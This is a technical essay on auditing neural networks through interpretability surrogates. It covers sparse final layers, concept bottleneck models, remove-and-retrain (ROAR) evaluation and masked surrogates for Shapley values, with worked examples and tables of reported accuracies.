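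The absolute values are what produce zeros. If the features are uncorrelated, and feature $j$ has covariance $c_j > 0$ with the target, its weight is

$$\beta_j = \frac{\max(c_j - \lambda\alpha,\ 0)}{1 + \lambda(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.99$, a feature with a covariance of 0.30 gets a weight of 0.20, and a feature with a covariance of 0.09 gets a weight of zero. Fifty features with a covariance of 0.09 would all get zero weight, although together they would explain 40 per cent of the target's variance, compared with 9 per cent for the single strong feature. On data like that, sparsity would reduce accuracy enough for the team to notice. When features overlap, the remaining features can supply much of the information in those the penalty removed, so accuracy may fall too little for the team to notice.

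The sparse final layer is trained to predict the correct labels, not the original network's outputs, so the training objective does not reward agreement with the original. On insult detection, one of the paper's text tasks, the sparse model is 77.14 per cent accurate and the original 72.72 per cent, so the two disagree on at least 4 per cent of the comments.

The sparse surrogate keeps the original network's features, so a feature that responds to chain-link fences in the surrogate also does so in the original. Only the final layer's weights are new, but changing them can greatly alter the network's behavior. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) argues that retraining this layer alone is enough to protect a network against misleading features.

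To find out what a feature responds to, Wong and colleagues generate an image that activates it as strongly as possible. They also use LIME, a tool that fits a small linear model to show which image patches or words drive an output. For text, they average LIME's weight for each word over many sentences and draw the top thirty words as a word cloud. LIME's linear model is itself a surrogate, so the description of each feature is approximate even when the layer above it is simple.

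### Accuracy and human understanding

On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of photographs, the sparse layer uses about 20 deep features per class instead of 2,048. Its accuracy is 72.24 per cent, against 74.03 for the original ("dense") layer. With these accuracies, the two models could disagree on as few as 1.8 per cent of the photographs if they made their mistakes on the same ones, or on 54 per cent if they made them on entirely different ones. The true figure is probably much nearer the low end, since the models share their features, but the accuracies alone don't establish that.

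The researchers then tested whether people could understand the sparse layer. They showed annotators five features that a layer used for an unnamed class and asked which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. Annotators guessed correctly 63 per cent of the time for the sparse model and 36 per cent for the dense model, where chance is 33 per cent. Some of that success came from photographs that belonged to the unnamed class, but the sparse layer's advantage was about as large when the highest-scoring photograph belonged to another class (57 per cent against 31).

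Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper in his Alignment Newsletter, praised the design for keeping people's prior knowledge out of the results. He also thought anyone who really understood the model should score above 95 per cent.

The more important limitation for an auditor is that the study didn't test whether seeing the sparse layer's features helps people predict the dense model's choices, which is how someone would use the sparse layer to understand the original. Annotators only guessed the choices of the model whose features they had just seen. The dense condition was also hard for a reason that has little to do with how sensible the layer is. Five features are a fair sample of the few dozen that the sparse layer uses for a class, but probably a poor sample of those the dense layer uses.

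### The largest weights in each layer

Another experiment measured how much of each layer's accuracy comes from its largest weights. The researchers kept only the top features by weight (ten per class for ImageNet, five for text), then only the rest. The text dataset here is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences labeled positive or negative.

| Task | Layer | All features | Top features only | The rest only |
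|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Dense | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 |
| ImageNet | Sparse | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| SST | Dense | 91.51 | 53.10 | 91.28 |
| SST | Sparse | 90.37 | 90.37 | 50.92 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Wong and colleagues.*

The sparse sentiment model relies entirely on five features, and without them its accuracy falls to about chance. Removing the dense model's own five most heavily weighted features lowers its accuracy by only 0.23 points, and those five alone are nearly useless for classifying sentiment. The claim that the model classifies sentiment using five features would therefore be true of the sparse model but false of the dense one, even though their accuracies differ by about one point.

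The gap is smaller on ImageNet, where the dense layer loses nearly 19 points of accuracy without its top ten features. On Places-10, a dataset of ten scene types, the dense layer scores 83.60 per cent with only its top ten features and 81.20 per cent without them. Either group of features is enough to classify most scenes correctly, and with this kind of overlap a refitted layer can end up with different weights.

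The experiment tests each layer with and without its own top features, so it doesn't show what happens when the dense layer loses the sparse layer's top features. The dense sentiment model does about as well without its own top features, so losing the sparse layer's would probably make little difference, but that is a guess. Removing features can also leave a classifier's threshold in the wrong place. On the insult task, where half the test set is insults, the dense layer scores exactly 50.00 per cent both with its top five features and without them. A classifier gets that score if it puts every comment in the same class, so the features may still carry information that the truncated layer doesn't use.

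### Where the two layers differ

The word clouds show some of the differences between the two sentiment models. The most important features for positive sentiment in the sparse model respond to positive words, but the second most important feature in the dense model responds to *negative* words. Someone who read only the sparse layer would therefore get too tidy a picture of the original model.

In Toxic-BERT, a public model that classifies comments as toxic or not, the sparse layer was more informative than the dense layer's largest weights. Earlier researchers had found that the model treats mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity. In the sparse version, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities make up 27 per cent of the word clouds for features that detect toxicity. In the dense version they make up only 7.5 per cent, even across the ten features with the largest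 weights. Perhaps the dense layer spreads the bias over many small weights, and the sparsity penalty concentrates it in a few. The original model does have this bias, since the earlier researchers measured it there using comments labelled by identity group.

Debiased-BERT is a version that its developers trained to remove this bias. Its sparse layer no longer uses identity words as signs of toxicity, but now uses them as signs of non-toxicity. They make up 43 per cent of the word clouds for features that detect non-toxic comments. Wong and colleagues tested this by adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse model had classified correctly. The sparse model then classified 74.4 per cent of them as non-toxic.

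The researchers ran the same edited comments through the original Debiased-BERT, which classified 62.2 per cent of them as non-toxic. The Alignment Newsletter accordingly reports that the attack also works with the dense layer. But we don't know how often the edits changed the dense model's prediction, because the researchers chose comments that the *sparse* model classified correctly and don't report how many of these the dense model already got wrong.

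The paper's accuracy figures give a lower bound on the share of comments that the added word flipped, if the comments came from the paper's balanced test set. On that set the dense model is 91.61 per cent accurate and the sparse model 87.59 per cent. In the worst case, every error was a missed toxic comment, so the dense model missed 16.8 per cent of the toxic comments and the sparse model caught 75.2 per cent. The dense model could then have misclassified at most 16.8/75.2, or 22 per cent, of the comments in the experiment before the edit. The added word therefore flipped at least 40 per cent of them.

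The finding therefore carries over, probably in a weaker form. It would be more convincing if the paper reported a control in which a neutral word was added instead, because some comments score so close to the 0.5 threshold that almost any extra word might change their classification. In the three examples the paper prints, the sparse model's toxicity score starts at 0.51 or 0.52.

Another experiment tested word swaps separately on the sparse model and the original dense model. To flip the sentiment of a sentence, the researchers picked a deep feature that responded to one of its words, then replaced the word with one that pushed the same feature the other way ("a marvel like none you've seen" became "a failure like none you've seen"). This worked 73.1 per cent of the time for the sparse model and 52.2 per cent for the dense model. According to the appendix, they chose each model's swaps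 using its own layer's features. The comparison therefore shows that the sparse model is easier to manipulate by reading its features, but not how often a swap designed on the sparse model works on the dense one.

| Experiment | Sparse model | Dense original | Same test on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "christianity" to toxic comments | 74.4% flipped | 62.2% called non-toxic | Yes |
| Paste a fence or water into a photograph | Prediction changed consistently | Changed "in some cases", no count | Yes |
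| Swap one word to flip sentiment | 73.1% flipped | 52.2% flipped | No, each had its own swaps |
| Guess the model's choice from five features | 63% right | 36% right | No, each had its own features |
| Set one deep feature to zero to correct a mistake | Over 30% of mistakes corrected | No result | No |

Only the first two rows are evidence about whether findings carry over to the original network. Both are encouraging, but neither is enough for an auditor to estimate how often a bug found in the sparse layer is also a bug in the original.

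The method can also miss bugs. In a separate study, annotators looked for a visual pattern shared by the photographs that most activated a feature, and judged whether the pattern belonged to the object or its surroundings. They identified a pattern more often for the sparse layer's features than for the dense layer's, but a smaller share of the sparse layer's patterns belonged to the surroundings. If the penalty tends to drop background features, an auditor who finds no bugs in the sparse layer can't conclude that the original network has none.

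### Adversarially trained networks

Wong and colleagues used adversarially trained networks for most of the image features shown in the paper's main text, for the guessing study and for the study of misclassifications. In adversarial training, each step slightly alters the training images in whatever way most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered images. When researchers generate an image that strongly activates one unit of an ordinary classifier, they often get an unreadable texture. Adversarially trained networks give much clearer pictures. The pictures for ordinary networks are in an appendix.

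An auditor of an ordinary classifier who follows that example replaces the whole network with an adversarially trained one, then replaces the last layer with a sparse one. The first change is much larger because adversarial training alters every layer. Even the claim that a given feature responds to fences no longer holds for the original network, which has no corresponding unit. Adversarial training also lowers the dense ImageNet model's accuracy from 74.03 to 61.23 per cent. The sparse model in the guessing study scored only 57.65 per cent and used 39 features per class, so the figures of 20 features and 63 per cent describe different networks.

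Adversarial training also seems to change which features matter. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed a linear model with core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only correlate with the core ones. In this model, ordinary training puts no weight on the spurious features, but adversarial training often does.

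If an attacker can move the input a straight-line distance of up to $\epsilon$, he can change a linear model's output by at most $\epsilon$ times the length of its weight vector. A model with a weight of 1 on the object has a weight vector of length 1. A model with weights of 0.5 on the object and 0.5 on a background that nearly always accompanies it gives almost the same outputs, but its weight vector has length 0.71. Adversarial training favours the second model because it is harder to attack. If the attacker instead has a separate limit for each feature, the two models are equally vulnerable.

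The same researchers tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks and found that these classifiers relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did. The effect was stronger with the straight-line limit, which Wong and colleagues used. So a background feature found in an adversarially trained network may matter much less in the ordinary one.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found 322 spurious features in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, such as bird feeders for the class "hummingbird". To check whether other classifiers relied on the same features, they collected real photographs for 100 of them, each showing the feature without the object, and ran these through dozens of other classifiers. They scored each classifier by how well its predicted probabilities separated these photographs from photographs of the class.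 A perfect score is 1, and lower scores indicate heavier reliance on the feature.

The adversarially trained network scored 0.630 and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.851. Other ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet scored between 0.748 and 0.882. The researchers conclude that the features carry over because they come from the training photographs, which all these networks share. They seem right about which features are involved, but the ordinary networks rely on them less. Part of the gap may come from differences in accuracy, since a weak classifier is also less confident about real hummingbirds.

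The way the photographs were chosen probably makes the features look more widely shared than they are. A photograph qualified only if at least two of four classifiers, three ordinary and one adversarially trained, mistook it for the class. This excluded photographs that fooled only the adversarially trained network.

Wong and colleagues fitted sparse layers to ordinary networks, including the one in their study of visual patterns, so Singla and Feizi (2021) go too far in *Salient ImageNet* when they object that the method can't be used to analyse the failures of ordinary networks at all. But their own procedure is a better way to use an adversarially trained network. They use its features only to locate regions of a photograph, and ask annotators whether each region is part of the object (core) or not (spurious). Then they add noise to those regions and measure how much accuracy an *ordinary*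 network loses, so the finding is about the ordinary network even though the hypothesis came from the adversarially trained one. For the class "drake", a male duck, adding noise to any of the spurious regions lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40 points, while adding noise to any of the core regions lowered it by less than 5.

### Product or probe

Wong and colleagues mostly present the sparse network as a replacement for the original. Findings about it then don't have to hold for the original, but accuracy drops by 1.8 points on ImageNet, 4.0 on Debiased-BERT's toxicity task and 5.9 on Places-10. If users also want the clearer pictures of an adversarially trained network, the drop on ImageNet is 14 points.

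Later methods lose less accuracy when they make the final layer sparse. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) reports better accuracy overall than the elastic net at the same level of sparsity, and 75.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with 0.24 per cent of the weights in use. Because the comparison is of accuracy, it is useful for deploying a sparse layer but gives little evidence about what the dense layer does.

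As the penalty weakens along the regularization path, features enter the model one at a time. In their appendix, Wong and colleagues suggest that this order may indicate how useful each feature is within the ordinary dense network.

The order can mislead badly. Suppose the target is the sum of two independent features, $B$ and $C$, each with a variance of 1. A third feature, $A$, is a noisy copy of that sum:

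$$y = B + C \qquad\qquad A = B + C + e, \quad \text{Var}(e) = 0.5$$

$A$ is the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.89 with the target, against 0.71 for each of the others. It therefore enters the path first, and a sparse enough model uses only $A$. But a dense model that fits the data perfectly has weights of 1 on $B$, 1 on $C$ and 0 on $A$. Someone who used the path as a probe would therefore conclude that $A$ is the most important feature, even though the original dense model doesn't use it.

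The auditor can easily catch this mistake by looking up the original dense layer's weight on any suspicious feature she finds in the sparse layer. To make the two layers' weights comparable, she should multiply the dense weight by the feature's standard deviation, because the sparse layer works with rescaled features. She should also compare the weight with those of the other classes, since adding the same amount to every class's weight on a feature leaves the predictions unchanged. A large weight doesn't prove that the feature decides many cases, but a negligible one is a good reason to doubt the bug report.

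She can also simplify the dense layer without refitting it. For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues multiply the deep features by the original's own weights, which gives each feature's contribution to the score. They then use principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of contributions that vary most across the class's training photographs. The class score is exactly a constant plus the sum of these components:

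$$f_k(x) = \text{constant}_k + \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

Here $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the contribution of component $l$ to the score for class $k$. Leaving out the small components makes the description approximate, but every component still describes the network under study. Labelling the ten most promising components for each of the thousand classes took one person about 13 hours. However, the researchers needed readable pictures of the components, so they too worked on an adversarially trained network. To treat other networks, they looked for the direction in each one that best matched a known spurious component and removed that direction's positive contribution. This raised the adversarially trained network's score from 0.630 to 0.763, but the ordinary ResNet-50's only from 0.851 to 0.860. The matched directions may capture only a small part of what the ordinary network does with these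 features.

### Layers of named concepts

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models also freeze the network, but they insert a new layer between the deep features and the final classifier. Each unit in this layer is supposed to measure a named concept, such as "yellow belly", and the new final classifier, which is often sparse, takes only these concepts as input. The auditor no longer has to work out what a feature responds to, but she has to trust that each unit measures the concept it is named after.

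Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that accuracy is no evidence for the names. Even random concepts can give competitive accuracy. To see how, suppose a network has two deep features, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the original's score for some bird is $2a_1 + a_2$. We make up two meaningless concepts:

$$c_1 = a_1 + 2a_2 \quad (\text{"yellow belly"}) \qquad\qquad c_2 = 3a_1 - a_2 \quad (\text{"black crown"})$$

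A new classifier with the score $\tfrac{5}{7}c_1 + \tfrac{3}{7}c_2$ then gives exactly the original's score for every photograph, because $5c_1 + 3c_2 = 14a_1 + 7a_2$. Its weights also seem to show that the network relies more on yellow bellies than on black crowns, which is nonsense. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the deep features vary in only $m$ independent directions and the original's last layer is linear, $m$ or more random concepts are enough for exact recovery. A sparse final classifier makes this harder because it can't combine many concepts. But the example shows that even perfect agreement with the original's outputs wouldn't validate a concept-based explanation.

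Real concept layers use learned concepts instead of random ones, and the paper identifies two ways learned concepts go wrong. Some developers learn the concepts from a separate labelled dataset, whose photographs may look different from those in the task. Others have a vision-language model label the task's own photographs, but its labels may contain consistent errors, which don't cancel out in training as random ones tend to. If the model always applies the labels "sky" and "clouds" together, the concept layer will learn to confuse them.

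When concepts are learned from a separate dataset, the researchers suggest training a simple classifier to distinguish that dataset's photographs from the task's. The more easily the classifier separates the two sets, the larger the expected error in the concepts. An auditor can run this check on her own photographs without concept labels.

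## Removing features and retraining to measure importance

One way to test whether a network depends on a feature is to blank the feature and measure how much worse the network performs. But the blanked input may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes it hard to tell whether the missing feature or the unusual input caused the drop. Retraining on inputs with the same gaps adds such inputs to the training data, but the result then describes the retrained network rather than the original.

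### Blanking a feature or refitting without it

These two approaches can give very different numbers even for the model with two noisy readings of one signal. That model has weights of 0.625 on $x_1$ and 0.3125 on $x_2$, and an R² of 0.9375. If we set $x_2$ to its average of 0 in every case and leave the weights alone, the output becomes $0.625x_1$, and the average squared error is

$$(1 - 0.625)^2 + 0.625^2 \times 0.1 = 0.180$$

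R² therefore falls to 0.820, whereas refitting without $x_2$ lowers it only to 0.909.

Blanking $x_2$ raises the error by 0.117. Refitting the model without $x_2$ raises it by only 0.028, which is the leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance of $x_2$. The difference of 0.089 comes from the weight on $x_1$. Without refitting, that weight stays at 0.625, which is right for a model that also has $x_2$ but too low for one that doesn't.

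If the instrument that measures $x_2$ breaks and reports only the average of $x_2$ from then on, the deployed model's error will rise by 0.117, because nobody has refitted the model. A developer deciding whether the next version needs the instrument would instead use 0.028, the rise in error when the model is retrained without $x_2$. An auditor who reported 0.028 for the deployed model would understate its dependence on $x_2$ by a factor of about four.

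A large LOCO value is good evidence that the original model relies on a feature, but a small value is inconclusive. When the feature is blanked, the original model uses only the remaining features, so it can't do better than the best model of its kind trained on them. If refitting finds that best model, blanking reduces performance by at least the LOCO value.

Blanking is less safe than the linear model makes it look. When $x_1$ is 2, $x_2$ averages about 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.54, so a value of 0 is more than three standard deviations below that average, although 0 is ordinary for $x_2$ on its own. The linear model applies the same two weights to this unusual pair as to any other. A deep network's weights are fitted to the combinations in its training data, and its output for other combinations can be almost arbitrary.

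### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this problem is for photographs. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet-50 that was 76.68 per cent accurate on ordinary photographs scored 0.5 per cent on the altered ones. New ResNet-50s trained on altered photographs scored 63.53 per cent. The altered photographs evidently still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

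They concluded that tests of attribution methods need retraining, and proposed a procedure called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Train a network, then use an attribution method to score every pixel of every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a chosen share of the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network, from random weights, on the altered training set.
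4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set. The further accuracy falls, the better the method's score.
5. Repeat the training five times, and compare the result with that of a random ranking.

The researchers tested 18 methods and variants on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, at five levels of removal. They also ran the opposite test, which keeps the highest-scoring pixels and blanks the rest. The two tests together required 540 altered datasets, and the researchers trained five networks on each.

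The researchers tested three basic methods. One takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Integrated gradients averages that gradient over a series of images that runs from solid black to the photograph, then multiplies the average by the pixel's value. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network. The researchers also tested methods that make 15 noisy copies of the photograph and combine the resulting maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps, SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. As controls, they used a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which finds edges in a photograph without using the network.

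| Ranking of pixels | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Sobel filter | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.1 | 63.3 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.4 | 53.4 |

*Accuracy of retrained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, in per cent, from Hooker and colleagues.*

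The result in the removal column made ROAR well known. Removing the pixels that the basic methods ranked highest reduced the retrained model's accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Plain SmoothGrad did no better, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than a random ranking.

The order of the methods nearly reverses in the other column, where the researchers kept the top tenth of the pixels. All three basic methods beat the random ranking, and VarGrad, the best method under removal, fell ten points below it. On the two smaller datasets, VarGrad beat the random ranking in both tests, but the basic methods still did better than VarGrad when the researchers kept the top tenth. Hooker and colleagues set the keeping test aside because most methods scored within a narrow range, but that seems too hasty. A method that finds the important pixels ought to do well on both tests, so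 scores on at least one test must also depend on something other than importance.

### Informative features and features in use

ROAR takes attribution maps from the original network but evaluates them using only other, retrained networks. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes its own attribution method, therefore describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features than a measurement of a particular model.

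ROAR can even give a false map a better score than a faithful one, because it counts lower accuracy after retraining as better. Suppose the original network uses only $x_2$, the noisier of the two readings. A faithful map ranks $x_2$ first, so ROAR removes $x_2$ and trains a new model on $x_1$, which reaches an R² of 0.909. A false map ranks $x_1$ first, so ROAR trains the new model on $x_2$, which reaches only 0.833.

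Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the maps, but argue that if accuracy falls when ROAR removes some pixels, those pixels were very likely informative to the original too. The argument about large LOCO values partly supports them, since an original that is no better than the best retrained network on blanked images must also lose accuracy. But it doesn't help when accuracy hardly falls, because the original may ignore the removed pixels, or it may depend on them while a new network finds the same information elsewhere. Hooker and colleagues mention this redundancy as a limitation, and test several levels of removal so that a sharp drop in accuracy can show when a whole group of redundant pixels has been removed.

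They validated ROAR on artificial data with 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

The task is to predict whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero, so only the first four features contain the signal $z$. The noise $\eta$ enters all 16 features, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ adds a little more noise to each. The researchers fitted a linear model by least squares, then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that contain no signal. With retraining, accuracy stayed high until all 12 were removed. Without retraining, it fell quickly, and the researchers concluded that blanking features had made a terrible ranking look good.

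But the fitted model does use those 12 features. Its weights are proportional to

$$a_j - c\,d_j, \qquad c = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{d} + 0.01}$$

For the 12 features without signal, $a_j$ is zero, so their weight is $-c\,d_j$. The model uses these features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. If we blank them, the model can no longer subtract the noise, and its predictions get worse. A retrained model can instead cancel the noise by comparing the four remaining features with one another. ROAR correctly shows that the task doesn't require the 12 features, but this model depends on them, so someone auditing it should use the blanking result.

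The experiment also doesn't separate two possible causes of the gap between 0.5 and 63.53 per cent on ImageNet. Some of the gap presumably comes from the original network's errors on unfamiliar inputs, and some may come from its reliance on pixels that the retrained network learned to do without.

### Information that removal leaves behind

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* for why respected attribution methods do so badly under ROAR. A network needn't learn every informative feature, so removing all the features it uses may still leave plenty for a new network to learn from. They call what is left residual information and trace much of it to features with negative attribution scores.

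Suppose a dataset contains 80 photographs of ballplayers with fences, 20 photographs of horses with fences, and no other fences. The original network uses a fence as evidence for "ballplayer" and against "horse". In the ballplayer photographs, the fence gets a high positive score, so ROAR removes it. In the horse photographs, the fence gets a negative score and stays. The share of photographs with fences that show horses therefore rises from 20 per cent to 100 per cent. A retrained network can then use a fence as evidence for "horse", the opposite of how the original network used it.

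Cai and colleagues prove that features shared between classes become more informative in this way under fairly general conditions. They also show that a feature can get a negative score even if it raises the score of the correct class. Networks usually turn class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a feature's effect depends on how much it raises one class's score relative to the others. If two classes start with equal scores, and a feature adds 1 to the score for "horse" and 2 to the score for "ballplayer", the probability of "horse" falls from 50 to 27 per cent.

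The simplest remedy is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. In the example, that would remove the fence from both kinds of photograph. Redundant features can still cause problems, so the researchers prefer to keep the top pixels and blank the rest. The attribution method then only has to find features that help the network, not every informative feature in the data. The researchers also reduce how much of the network changes, either by fine-tuning the original on the blanked images or by updating only its last layer.

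They compared these procedures on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (both photographs), which each have ten classes. In every case they blanked 90 per cent of the pixels and averaged the results of five runs.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove top pixels, retrain (lower is better) | 78.6 / 97.0 | 63.3 / 79.5 | 60.2 / 60.7 |
| Keep top pixels, retrain (higher is better) | 78.6 / 99.0 | 63.3 / 83.9 | 60.2 / 72.0 |
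| Keep top pixels, fine-tune (higher is better) | 56.0 / 99.0 | 42.2 / 70.0 | 33.9 / 42.6 |
| Keep top pixels, update last layer (higher is better) | 32.9 / 96.5 | 19.1 / 31.6 | 15.3 / 36.3 |

*Accuracy in per cent with a random ranking / with integrated gradients, from Cai and colleagues.*

Integrated gradients does worse than chance under ROAR but better than chance in all the tests that keep pixels instead of removing them. On MNIST, networks retrained on only the tenth of pixels it ranks most negative reach 97.0 per cent accuracy, and those retrained on only the most positive tenth reach 99.0 per cent. High accuracy after removal is therefore poor evidence that integrated gradients missed the important pixels.

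Cai and colleagues support their tests partly by arguing that the results match theory, from which they expect integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient. This is a little circular, because people run such tests to find out whether the theory holds in practice. The expected order did not hold on ImageNet for SwinT, a transformer that classifies images. When they kept the top tenth of the pixels and updated the last layer, integrated gradients scored 9.9 per cent, barely above the random ranking's 8.0, while a smoothed version of it scored 42.9. They blame integrated gradients rather than the test, and show images in which the method gave high scores to uninformative regions.

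The sign problem also doesn't fully explain the ROAR results. Hooker and colleagues squared the basic methods' scores, which removes the sign. The methods went from slightly worse than random to slightly better, still far below VarGrad.

Retraining only the last layer keeps the evaluation closer to the original network, and Cai and colleagues estimate that it is a hundred times faster than full retraining. But the frozen layers still receive inputs unlike any they were trained on. With 90 per cent of pixels blanked at random, a ResNet-50 scores 0.5 per cent on ImageNet without retraining, 13.0 per cent with a new last layer and 63.5 per cent with full retraining. The comparison is rough because these figures come from two papers with different set-ups, but unfamiliar inputs are still a bigger problem when less of the network is retrained.

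The positions of the blanks can leak information too. If an attribution method tended to pick the top left corner for cats and the bottom right for dogs, a retrained network could tell cats from dogs by the positions of the blanks. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) raises this objection to ROAR. The original network can't have learned to do this, because its training images had no blanks.

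### Blurred maps that score better

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so a network can guess most scattered missing pixels from the ones around them. Removing a solid block takes away those neighbours too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared random scattered removal with random block removal on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. With 30 per cent of the pixels removed, retrained networks scored 72.7 per cent after scattered removal and 43.8 per cent after block removal. At the highest level of removal, the scores were 62.0 and 5.3 per cent. Neither method used any information from a trained network, but block removal would look like an excellent attribution method because it lowered the scores so much.

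An attribution method might therefore benefit from producing blurry maps, whose top pixels form clumps. To test this, the researchers blurred maps from six main methods, either with a Gaussian filter, which averages each pixel with its surroundings, or by giving each pixel the highest score in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. They then ran ROAR with the original and blurred maps on CUB-200, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), removing 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the pixels and averaging the results over five trials.

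Blurring uses only the map. It doesn't consult the network or the photograph, so it can't add information about the network. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this precise:

$$I(E; A \mid X) \ge I(E; \tilde{A} \mid X)$$

Here $I$ measures how much information one quantity gives about another, $E$ is the explanation method applied to the network, $A$ is the map it produces, $\tilde{A}$ is the blurred map, and $X$ is the photograph. Despite this, blurring generally improved the ROAR scores, most of all on CUB-200. Grad-CAM was an exception, probably because its maps are already coarse.

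The researchers also compared the unblurred maps of different methods. They measured roughness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels in the mask. Across methods, a linear fit of retrained accuracy to roughness had an R² between 0.83 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and the level of removal. Methods with blurrier maps had better ROAR scores. Blurring had a similar effect in ROAD, a later variant designed to stop information leaking through the shape of the blanks.

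*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) gave an earlier hint of this. Its method scored slightly below two others under ROAR on CIFAR-10. The paper suggests that the other two may have benefited from smoother maps, and it reports that smoothing its own maps nearly eliminated the difference.

A defender of ROAR can reasonably answer the argument from information theory by saying that blurring may make a map rank pixels more accurately even though it adds no information. Averaging repeated measurements often improves an estimate in the same way. A higher score after blurring could therefore reflect a real improvement in the ranking. This reply does not refute the claim in the 2026 version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a better ROAR ranking is not, by itself, evidence that a map contains more information about the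 model.

The random blocks show that a method can beat ROAR's usual random baseline merely by removing pixels in clumps. Clumping may also explain why VarGrad does so well on ImageNet when the pixels it ranks highest are removed, and so badly when they are kept. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to remove whole objects. Removing a clump takes out pixels along with the neighbours that could replace them, while keeping a clump fills the allowance with pixels that largely repeat one another. VarGrad may also find the right objects, but comparing it with scattered random pixels can't show that. Random blocks would make a fairer baseline, and Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry each method's maps are alongside its ROAR score.

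### Models trained to accept missing inputs

ROAR needs new networks for every attribution method and every level of removal. It is cheaper to train one surrogate that can cope with any pattern of gaps. For each training example, one picks a random subset $S$ of the features, replaces the others with a mask value, and trains the surrogate to predict the label from what is left. Jethani and colleagues write the objective as

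$$\min_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{S} \left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big( F(y \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\text{surr}}(y \mid m(x,S); \beta) \big) \right]$$

Here $m(x,S)$ is the input with everything outside $S$ masked, $\beta$ is the surrogate's weights, and $F(y \mid x)$ is the true probability of each label given the whole input. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. If training succeeds completely, the surrogate outputs $F(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of each label given only the features in $S$. Because features are masked at random during training, the surrogate can't learn to predict the label from which positions a particular attribution method chooses.

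Such a surrogate also supplies $v(S)$, the quantity that Shapley values require, for every subset of the features. Some methods then train a second network to output the Shapley values directly. One such method, FastSHAP, explained 2,500 retinal photographs in 40 seconds, compared with more than four days for ordinary Shapley estimation, but it first needed about two and a half days of training. An auditor who uses FastSHAP relies on two trained models, the surrogate and the second network, to learn about the original.

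The objective above does not include the original network. Jethani and colleagues gave their surrogates the same architecture and training procedure as the originals, and checked that the two performed equally well on complete inputs. They measured performance with AUROC, which for a yes-or-no task is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For detecting a heart condition from electrocardiograms, both models scored 0.997. For grading eye disease in retinal photographs (the Eye-PACs dataset), the original scored 0.947 and the surrogate 0.951. For predicting hospital readmission from discharge summaries, the original scored 0.775 and the surrogate 0.774.

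The paper calls this a sanity check, and it does rule out a surrogate that has failed to learn the task. But it compares the models' accuracy, not which features they rely on. On the retinal photographs, the models' AUROCs differed, so their outputs can't have been identical.

The two readings show what the check can miss. Let the original be the model that uses only $x_1$, with an R² of 0.909. A surrogate of this kind, trained with squared error, would learn the best prediction for each subset: $0.909x_1$ from the first reading, $0.833x_2$ from the second, and $0.625x_1 + 0.3125x_2$ from both. For a case where both readings are 1, the Shapley value of $x_2$ is

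$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.833 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9375 - 0.909) = 0.43$$

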